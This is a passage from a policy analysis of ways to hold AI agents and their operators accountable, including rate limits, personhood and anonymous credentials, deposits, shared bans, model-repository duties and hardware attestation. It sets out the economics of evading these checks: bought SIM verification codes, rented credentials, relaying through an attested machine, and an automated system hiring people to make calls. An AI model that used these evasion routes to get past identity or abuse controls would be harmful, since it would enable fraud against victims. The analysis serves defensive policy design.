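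| p₂ | Shared abuse reports and linked records | Deployers, cloud companies, police | Some companies share reports | New accounts and network addresses |
| S | Revocation across services | Services that share a list or a moderator | Design stage for anonymous credentials | A replacement credential |
| S | Liability | Lawmakers, courts | Mostly proposals | Operators who are hidden or abroad |

### Limits on payments and calls

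Chan and colleagues favour IDs mainly where agents move money or contact people. They suggest that governments could require IDs at the most consequential services, such as banks handling large transactions. Other services could set lower limits for agents without an ID. For example, a phone company might connect 20 calls a day for an unidentified agent and far more for an identified one.

A scammer who wants to make 10,000 calls a day would then need 500 accounts, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how much an account costs. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) similarly argues that a website's rate limit is useful only if it depends on something that an attacker can't cheaply obtain in bulk.

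Many services rely on a phone number for this, which they check by texting a code. Vendors with large banks of SIM cards, known as SIM farms, sell these codes to people who want fake accounts. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index that tracks the codes' prices. In the year to July 2025, the average code cost $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. If the phone company relied on such a check, 500 accounts would cost the scammer $130 at the American price and $2,465 at the Japanese one.

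Both amounts are well below the $7,000 at which evasion stopped being profitable in the worked example. But the Japanese price is 19 times the American one. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. This suggests that rules made for other purposes can raise c considerably, though it doesn't show that Japan has less misuse as a result.

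A bank can also cap how much money a new account can receive. A scammer with five hundred agents may collect all the victims' payments in a single account, and the cap would force the scammer to open more accounts.

An AI agent that can't make a phone call itself can hire a person to make it. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined a marketplace where software can post paid tasks for people, and found seven tasks from one automated system that told workers to phone a particular organisation and send the answers to a web address. The system collected the answers without human review. A phone company would see only an ordinary customer making a call. But a hired caller costs far more than software and may realise what the task is for, so this method suits a few valuable calls better than a mass campaign.

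### When a missing ID is suspicious

An earlier example showed that malicious agents are easier to find once most honest ones register. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a service handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 1% are malicious, and that 80% of the malicious ones are unregistered. That makes 8,000 unregistered malicious sessions. If m is the malicious share of all sessions, u the share of malicious sessions that are unregistered and r the share of honest sessions that are registered, the malicious share of unregistered sessions is:

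mu ÷ (mu + (1 − m)(1 − r))

| Honest sessions that are registered | Honest sessions without an ID | Malicious share of sessions without an ID | Honest sessions blocked for each malicious one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 693,000 | 1.1% | 87 |
| 80% | 198,000 | 3.9% | 25 |
| 95% | 49,500 | 14% | 6 |
| 99% | 9,900 | 45% | 1.2 |

When 30% of honest sessions are registered, a missing ID barely raises the chance that a session is malicious above the 1% rate for all sessions. At 95%, a missing ID justifies an extra check or a lower limit, but blocking every session without one would still turn away six honest sessions for each malicious one. These figures assume that only a fifth of malicious sessions are registered. If borrowed IDs became common and that share rose to 60%, the malicious share of unregistered sessions at 95% honest registration would fall from 14% to about 7.5%.

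*Personhood credentials* (2024) argues that a missing credential can become informative even if nobody has to show one. Trustworthy operators have a reason to prove that they are trustworthy, so observers start to suspect agents whose operators don't. The table shows why this may take a long time to begin. While few honest people have registered, services learn little from a missing ID and have little reason to treat registered agents better. A service could get past this stage by offering registered agents benefits, such as higher limits, from the start. Some honest people will still stay unregistered to protect their privacy.

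### Per-person credentials and deposits

A personhood credential certifies that its holder is a real person who hasn't already received one from the same issuer. It doesn't have to reveal the person's name. *Personhood credentials* proposes having several issuers, so that people can choose between them but can hold only a limited number of credentials. A service could then count the accounts opened with each credential and refuse to open more than a set number.

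Services could instead ask for a deposit and keep it if the account misbehaved. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) analyses how these approaches differ over time. It defines C(s,T) as the least an adversary must spend to have the influence of s separate participants for T periods. If the adversary can divide a resource, add up the influence it brings, reuse it and transfer it between identities, as with money, C(s,T) grows more slowly than s × T. If each participant needs a separate channel with limited capacity that nobody can transfer or save up, C(s,T) grows at least in proportion to s × T.

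An adversary who opens 100 accounts with a $100 deposit each ties up $10,000, but can use the accounts for years and then get the money back, losing only the interest. If each account instead needed a different person to confirm their identity every month, and people charged $30 to do it, the same 100 accounts would cost $3,000 a month, or $36,000 a year. *SoK* (2023), an analysis of ways to verify users, estimates a one-off cost of $200 for a fake ID, and recurring costs of $4,000 a month for each employee in an attack and $1,500 a month for rent.

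A deposit works better if the service detects abuse quickly. A scammer who loses a $200 deposit after 100 calls has paid $2 per call, compared with 2 cents if the service takes 10,000 calls to notice. But a large deposit keeps out people who can't afford it, and wrongly confiscating one does more harm than wrongly closing a free account.

Maleki and colleagues studied open networks such as blockchains and have not tested their results on AI agents. They also warn that people can resell credentials or complete the checks for someone else. If that happens, an adversary facing a per-person limit must still pay for each person, but the price may be low.

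### Shared reports, bans and liability

A ban from one service is a small penalty if the agent can move to another. Companies can increase this penalty by telling one another about abuse. After the distillation campaigns described earlier, Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators of the activity with other laboratories, cloud companies and authorities. It also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most. Shared reports can also raise p₂, because one company may have the payment record and another the network address.

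Services can act together against an agent only if they all recognise it. Chan and colleagues note that agent IDs therefore depend on wide adoption, whereas a tool for undoing an agent's mistakes is useful to the first company that installs it. Even a ban that every service enforces will deter few people unless new identities are hard to get.

Shared bans also give people a new way to harm one another. Techdirt warns that long-lived identifiers make false reporting and coercion possible. A competitor could do far more damage by getting a shop's agent banned everywhere than by getting it banned from a single site. Services that share bans therefore need to share the evidence and reverse mistaken bans on every service.

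Companies that vouch for users can be held responsible for misuse even when the offender can't be caught. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) describes a mild version, in which an AI platform vouches for its users and loses the trust of others if it vouches for too many requests. A government could go further and make companies that issue credentials carelessly pay part of the victims' losses. Such a company has a known name and assets, so it is much more likely to be penalized than a hidden scammer. The main drawback is that companies may protect themselves by rejecting honest customers who are hard to verify.

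### Duties on model repositories

Sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai make it easy to find models to self-host, and California will soon regulate what they can offer. According to ETO AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, from 1 January 2027 a hosting platform may not knowingly make available a generative AI system that fails to put the required disclosures in its output. For example, users must be able to add a visible label. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) says this covers any site that lets Californians download a generative AI system's code or weights, whether free or paid.

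National Law Review notes that the disclosure duties cover images, video and audio but not text, so they would not cover a model that writes scam emails. The word "knowingly" may also protect a repository that does little to check the models it hosts. A model that complies when downloaded may stop complying afterwards, since whoever runs it can leave out the watermark.

Civitai's ban shows how models can move to other sites. In May 2025 the site banned models designed to imitate real people, many of which users had made for non-consensual pornography. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai cited pressure from payment processors and new laws. Users then organised to save the models and by July had put more than 5,000 on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. They had time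 to copy the models because Civitai announced the ban before removing them.

*Monet* (2026) calls such models "banned-but-alive". It traces many harmful image models to CivArchive, a site that indexes copies stored in a small number of Hugging Face repositories. Most of those repositories have no meaningful description of their contents. Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report harmful models, so its moderators are less likely to learn of the ones in these repositories. CivArchive publishes no content policy or takedown procedure.

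A later version of *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that a May 2026 search of Civitai and Hugging Face for terms often associated with sexual deepfakes found more than 29,000 models. This is only a rough indication of scale, because the terms included ordinary words such as "realistic" and "girl", which could also match unrelated models.

Repositories could make re-uploading harder by sharing lists of banned files. Comparing files would catch exact copies, and comparing weights might catch altered ones, but researchers have tested methods like SELF on language models, whereas many of these files are small add-ons for image models. As *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) observes, a ban doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded, so it mainly makes evasion harder for newcomers, who have to find out where the copies went. None of these sources measures whether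 fewer people made deepfakes after Civitai's ban.

### Hardware that attests to its model

A chip maker can build a secret key into a chip that the chip's owner can't read. When a machine loads a model, the chip can calculate a hash of the weights and software and sign it with the key. A bank could then verify the signature with the maker's public key and check the hash against a register of models. This would solve the self-hosting problem described earlier, where someone gets an ID for one model and loads another.

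Attestation is established for phones and computers. Mozilla describes how Apple's Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022, let a device prove to websites that it runs acceptable software. For an AI model, the signed report also has to cover the weights, and services have to request the report.

The report would prove only what is loaded on the machine that signed it. An operator could load a registered model on an attested machine and use it to relay text from an unregistered model. Maleki and colleagues list relaying and renting out attestations among the ways such systems fail in practice. A registered model may also follow harmful instructions, so the bank still has to watch what the agent does.

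Honest people who customise their models would have problems too. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so every fine-tuned version would need its own entry in the register. Anyone whose graphics card can't produce a signed report would count as unidentified.

### Several checks at once

Three checks that each stop 80% of fraudulent applications will together stop 99.2% only if the checks are independent and failing any one of them makes the identity useless. Under those conditions, an offender would need an average of 1 ÷ 0.2³ = 125 false identities to get one through.

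If the offender can retry each check separately, the tries add up instead of multiplying, so they need about five at each check, or 15 in total. If an identity that passes the first check always passes the others too, the second and third checks add nothing, and the offender needs only five identities.

The market for phone verification resembles the last case. Anton Dek, one of the University of Cambridge researchers, says vendors can use one SIM card on hundreds of platforms, recovering its cost by selling codes for popular apps and then profiting from the rest. A scheme that relied on three phone-verified accounts would therefore provide little more protection than a single phone check. Dek also notes that some platforms ban a network address after a failed registration, which is closer to the first case because the offender loses the use of something they paid for.

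Checks are more likely to multiply the cost of evasion when they test different things at different times. A service could require a per-person credential at sign-up, raise an account's limits only after weeks of normal use, and hold large payments until the recipient's bank has checked who owns the account. A rented identity would pass the first check but wouldn't shorten the second or provide a bank account for the third. A criminal supplier could still sell an identity, an established account and a bank account together, so a scheme's operators should test combinations of checks rather than multiply the results of separate tests.

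### The price for honest users

Every measure that makes evasion harder also affects people who have nothing to hide. Chan and colleagues point out that even if an ID contains no name, the times and details of an agent's activities may be enough to identify its user, and that a government could force a deployer to reveal who the user is. Companies or political campaigns could also recognise a person's agent and try to influence what it buys or recommends. Services might use IDs to rank people by apparent risk and deny access to some who have done nothing wrong.

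Frequent identity checks create records that thieves can steal, and they may also make people easier to trick. *Personhood credentials* describes how a dishonest website could tell users they need to upload a government ID to renew their credential, then keep the pictures. Biometric schemes can put particular pressure on poor people. EPIC's *Paying for Iris Scans* quotes a bus terminal worker in Nairobi who said, "Right now life isn't easy," and hoped to be paid for an iris scan.

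As with SIM cards, many people could not register at all. *Personhood credentials* cites an estimate that 3.3 billion people have no official digital identity for online transactions. Other people lose access because of someone else's misuse. Cloudflare notes that when a website blocks an AI platform after an attack, it may also block every honest customer of that platform.

Whoever decides which credentials count also gains power over everyone else. In 2023 Google abandoned Web Environment Integrity, a plan for devices to prove to websites which browser and operating system they were running. Mozilla argues that if sites had admitted only approved browsers, building a new one would have become almost impossible. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) proposes testing any such system by whether people anywhere in the world can build their own device and browser, use any operating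 system and still reach the Web. Hardware attestation would fail this test if services accepted nothing else.

### Anonymous credentials

Anonymous credentials are the main attempt to limit misuse without these costs. They let a person prove something, such as being below a rate limit, without revealing who they are or letting websites link their visits. The basic technique is a blind signature. As Cloudflare describes it:

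1. The user's software creates a random number and disguises it.
2. An issuer checks the user, for example through an existing account, and signs the disguised number without seeing the original.
3. The software removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number.
4. A website checks the signature and makes sure that nobody has used the number before.

In Privacy Pass, an internet standard that handles billions of tokens a day on Cloudflare's network, the issuer can't recognise a token's number when it reappears, so it doesn't know which sites the user visits. The standard's main weakness against misuse is that a website can't cancel tokens after it detects an attack, so a user who receives 100 tokens and misbehaves with the first still has 99 left.

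A newer design, Anonymous Credit Tokens, puts a hidden balance in the credential. After each visit, the website raises or lowers the balance without seeing it and returns the updated credential. It can ban a user by not returning a credential.

PACT (Private Access Control Tokens) would extend this across the Web. *PACT the open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (rud.is, 2026) reports that Cloudflare announced the project on 22 June with Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Shopify. A site where someone has a subscription or long-standing account would vouch for them. Their browser would exchange that endorsement for a credential from a moderator, which keeps the balance for one or more websites. Bad behaviour on one of these sites would reduce access to all of them. An agent could carry its user's credential, making the user accountable for the agent, or the company running the agent could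 vouch for it.

According to The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*, PACT is meant to separate authorised agents from malicious bots, not to stop automation. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a related system for agents that would let websites set rate limits without tying requests to a particular sender. Both proposals are still drafts, and Mozilla says PACT needs thorough privacy and security analysis.

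To protect users, PACT prevents the moderator from seeing which site vouched for them. The moderator therefore has to give all newcomers the same initial access, which in practice is no more than it would give to newcomers from the weakest site. An attacker will look for that site. People no site has vouched for would fall back on CAPTCHAs or new accounts, and so could attackers. Mozilla hopes to calculate how much abuse comes from each site's users without identifying anyone, so that moderators can drop the bad sites.

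Another objection, made in the title of the rud.is post, is that PACT would create a "trust oligopoly". Mozilla accepts that moderators covering many sites could concentrate power, but argues that each site could choose its moderator and each moderator could choose its sources. That choice may do little to prevent concentration if most sites choose the same large company, as many already do for protection against bots.

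It is harder to stop people from lending or selling credentials, because privacy protections keep the issuer from seeing where a credential is used. The issuer can't notice, for example, that one has moved from Nairobi to Moscow. *Personhood credentials* warns of "authentication farms", where people pass the check and then hand their accounts to software. It recommends short expiry dates, regular checks that the original holder is still present, and limits on the number of accounts per credential.

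Those limits affect the price considerably. Suppose a scammer needs 500 accounts and can rent a person's credential for $30 a month. At one account per credential, the accounts cost $15,000 a month. At three, they cost about $5,000, which is below the break-even point in the worked example. If each person could also hold credentials from ten issuers and rented out all ten for a total of $30, the scammer would need only 17 people and would pay about $500 a month. Letting people choose among several issuers protects honest people's privacy, but it therefore also makes evasion cheaper.

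The trade in Worldcoin iris scans described earlier is evidence that some people will sell their credentials. Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication but some aren't buying it* reports that the scheme, now called World, has 18 million users, who have used their credentials 150 million times. The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023) reports that the company acknowledged a black market that year and planned measures against it. EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project* relays a more recent allegation that a market in verified accounts has emerged, but gives no figures for its size. On the marketplace for hired humans, one advertiser offered $60 an hour for someone to pose as another person in job interviews and work messages. A related advertisement attracted 72 applications.

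Anonymous credentials also do little to help the police. They raise c and let services withdraw access, but they leave p₂ unchanged or lower it, because nobody can trace the credential to a person. According to Cloudflare, a system for controlling access can be any two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable, but not all three. A website that wants to slow spam can accept anonymity, while a bank transferring someone's savings probably needs a name that a court can obtain.

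### Stating what a scheme achieves

Identification cannot stop all anonymous AI misuse, because people can buy someone else's account. Instead of promising to stop it, a government could publish figures on how difficult evasion is and whether the scheme is helping.

| Figure | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Price per evasion | Buy false identities regularly and divide the price by the share that work | It leaves out identities that people steal or borrow from friends |
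| Time to return after a ban | Link new accounts to banned ones | It misses people who return unrecognised |
| Share of harmful events traced | Divide events traced to the real operator by all reported events | Victims don't report everything, and a borrowed name can look like a success |
| False accusations | Count successful appeals and review a random sample of bans | Many innocent people never appeal |
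| Displacement | Compare total harm inside and outside the scheme | Total harm also changes for other reasons |

Researchers already measure the first of these for social media. *Social Media Manipulation 2022/2023*, from the NATO-accredited research centre StratCom COE, combined the lowest price for a fake account with a rating of how hard one was to create. It ranked Facebook best at blocking fake accounts. Yet the Cambridge index later listed accounts for Meta, Facebook's owner, among the cheapest, at $0.08 per verification.

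These findings may be compatible, because a low price can reflect a poor product. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% with another. At 10 cents a try, a working account would cost about 48 cents from the first vendor and 11 cents from the second. A register of advertised prices alone would not show this difference.

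Test purchases can also show how well services remove accounts. In NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation 2024*, researchers bought fake engagement and found that X removed 50% of the fake accounts they identified, while most platforms struggled. Repeating such a test after a rule change would show whether the rule had any effect. The tests should report how long removal took as well as the removal rate, because that time determines what each day of use costs the buyer.

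With these figures, a scheme's administrators could make claims that others can check. For example, they might report that a working false identity costs $60, up from $20 a year earlier, and that banned operators take a median of nine days to return. They might also report that investigators trace 15% of reported harmful events to the right operator, and that one ban in 200 is wrong. Critics could then dispute the figures or argue that the gain is too small to justify the scheme, which is harder to do with a promise to make AI accountable.

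Displacement is the hardest of these to measure. The Cambridge researchers observed it in the market for fake accounts. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, vendors stopped selling verifications with Russian numbers as of September 2025, but vendors based in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. A Russian regulator counting only Russian numbers would have concluded that the ban had worked completely. For AI misuse, surveys of victims would measure displacement better than deployers' own reports, because victims can report losing money to a scam caller without knowing which model the caller used or where it ran.
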